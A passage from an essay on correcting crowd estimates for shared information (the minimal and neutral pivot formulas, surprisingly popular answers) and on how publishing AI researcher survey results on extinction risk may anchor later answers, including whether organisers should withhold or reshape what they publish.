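*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, by Palley and Soll, extends the idea to numerical estimates. Each person gives their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. Let *F* be the average estimate and *G* the average guess. The simplest version of the correction, called the minimal pivot, is

corrected estimate = *F* + (*F* − *G*) = 2*F* − *G*

Suppose everyone has seen a published figure of 5% and also has private evidence, which averages 15%. The two sources are equally reliable, so people weight them equally, and their estimates average 10%. When people guess what others will say, they know the others have seen the 5% but have to infer the others' private evidence. They expect that evidence to match their own best estimate, which averages 10%, so their guesses average halfway between 5% and 10%, or 7.5%. The correction gives 2 × 10% −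 7.5% = 12.5%.

With a large crowd, the best estimate in this example is close to 15%, because averaging cancels only the private errors. The minimal pivot moves the average only halfway to that figure. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes doubling the correction to 3*F* − 2*G*, which here gives exactly 15%. It was more accurate than the plain average in all twelve datasets he tried, which included calorie counts, grocery prices and basketball results.

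### Why these corrections are hard to trust for AI risk

Researchers could check these methods on state capitals and grocery prices because they knew the answers. Prelec and colleagues argue that their rule can also handle questions nobody can verify, but they acknowledge that it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest adding "given current evidence" to such questions, which would be sensible for questions about extinction risk too.

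A gap between answers and predictions can also arise because respondents misjudge how worried their colleagues are. In the 2023 ESPAI, 47% of respondents to the general question gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If they had predicted that only 30% would do so, "at least 10%" would be the surprisingly popular answer. But they might have predicted 30% simply because their colleagues rarely talk about extinction at work. In that case, the gap would not be evidence about whether their colleagues' worry was justified.

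Publication makes this worse, because researchers who have read that 47% of their colleagues gave at least 10% will tend to predict something close to 47%, whatever private evidence they have. The gap that the rule depends on then disappears. The numerical correction fails in the same way. If everyone knows that the last mean was 16.2% and guesses 16.2% again, an unchanged average gets no correction, however much people have copied. Organisers who want to use these methods should therefore ask for the predictions before a question's results become well known, which is no longer possible for ESPAI's extinction question.

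Palley and Soll's correction also works less well for low probabilities. In an online appendix, they report that it helped most when people were estimating the bias of a coin that landed heads about half the time, and less when the true probability was close to 0 or 1. It can even produce impossible results, such as −1% when people's estimates average 3% and their guesses about others' estimates average 7%.

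### Should organisers hold back their results?

If published figures bias later answers, organisers could delay publishing them or keep them private. To protect the next round, they would have to wait until people had finished answering it, which would take a year or more for a yearly survey. That would be a serious drawback when opinion changes quickly. For example, if AI Impacts had held back the 2023 round of ESPAI, readers would have had to wait at least another year to learn of the 13-year shift in timelines.

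AI Impacts argues for prompt publication in its FAQ. The survey showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that none do, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and AI Impacts argues that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. These arguments support releasing the results even if the 5% is a poor forecast.

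If organisers withheld a survey, the next respondents would still be influenced by prominent people's estimates, market prices and chatbots' answers, and would have less to compare them with. Secrecy therefore has a small and uncertain benefit, and it clearly harms readers. Organisers can get much of the same benefit while still publishing the results, by leaving past results out of their invitations and asking for independent impressions.

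The case for changing what they publish is stronger. A median of 5% on its own doesn't show how widely the answers vary. On the survey's separate question about long-run impact, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A chart of all the answers would make it harder to mistake 5% for a consensus and give readers no single number to copy.

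Publishing the full distribution might not stop anchoring, though. Four experiments in *The Interval Anchoring Effect* found that ranges, such as a price of $800 to $1,200, anchor people's judgements just as single numbers do. Journalists would probably still pick one number for the headline. But the full distribution is easy to publish, and organisers could test its effect by adding a fourth group to the randomised experiment and showing it the chart instead of an average.
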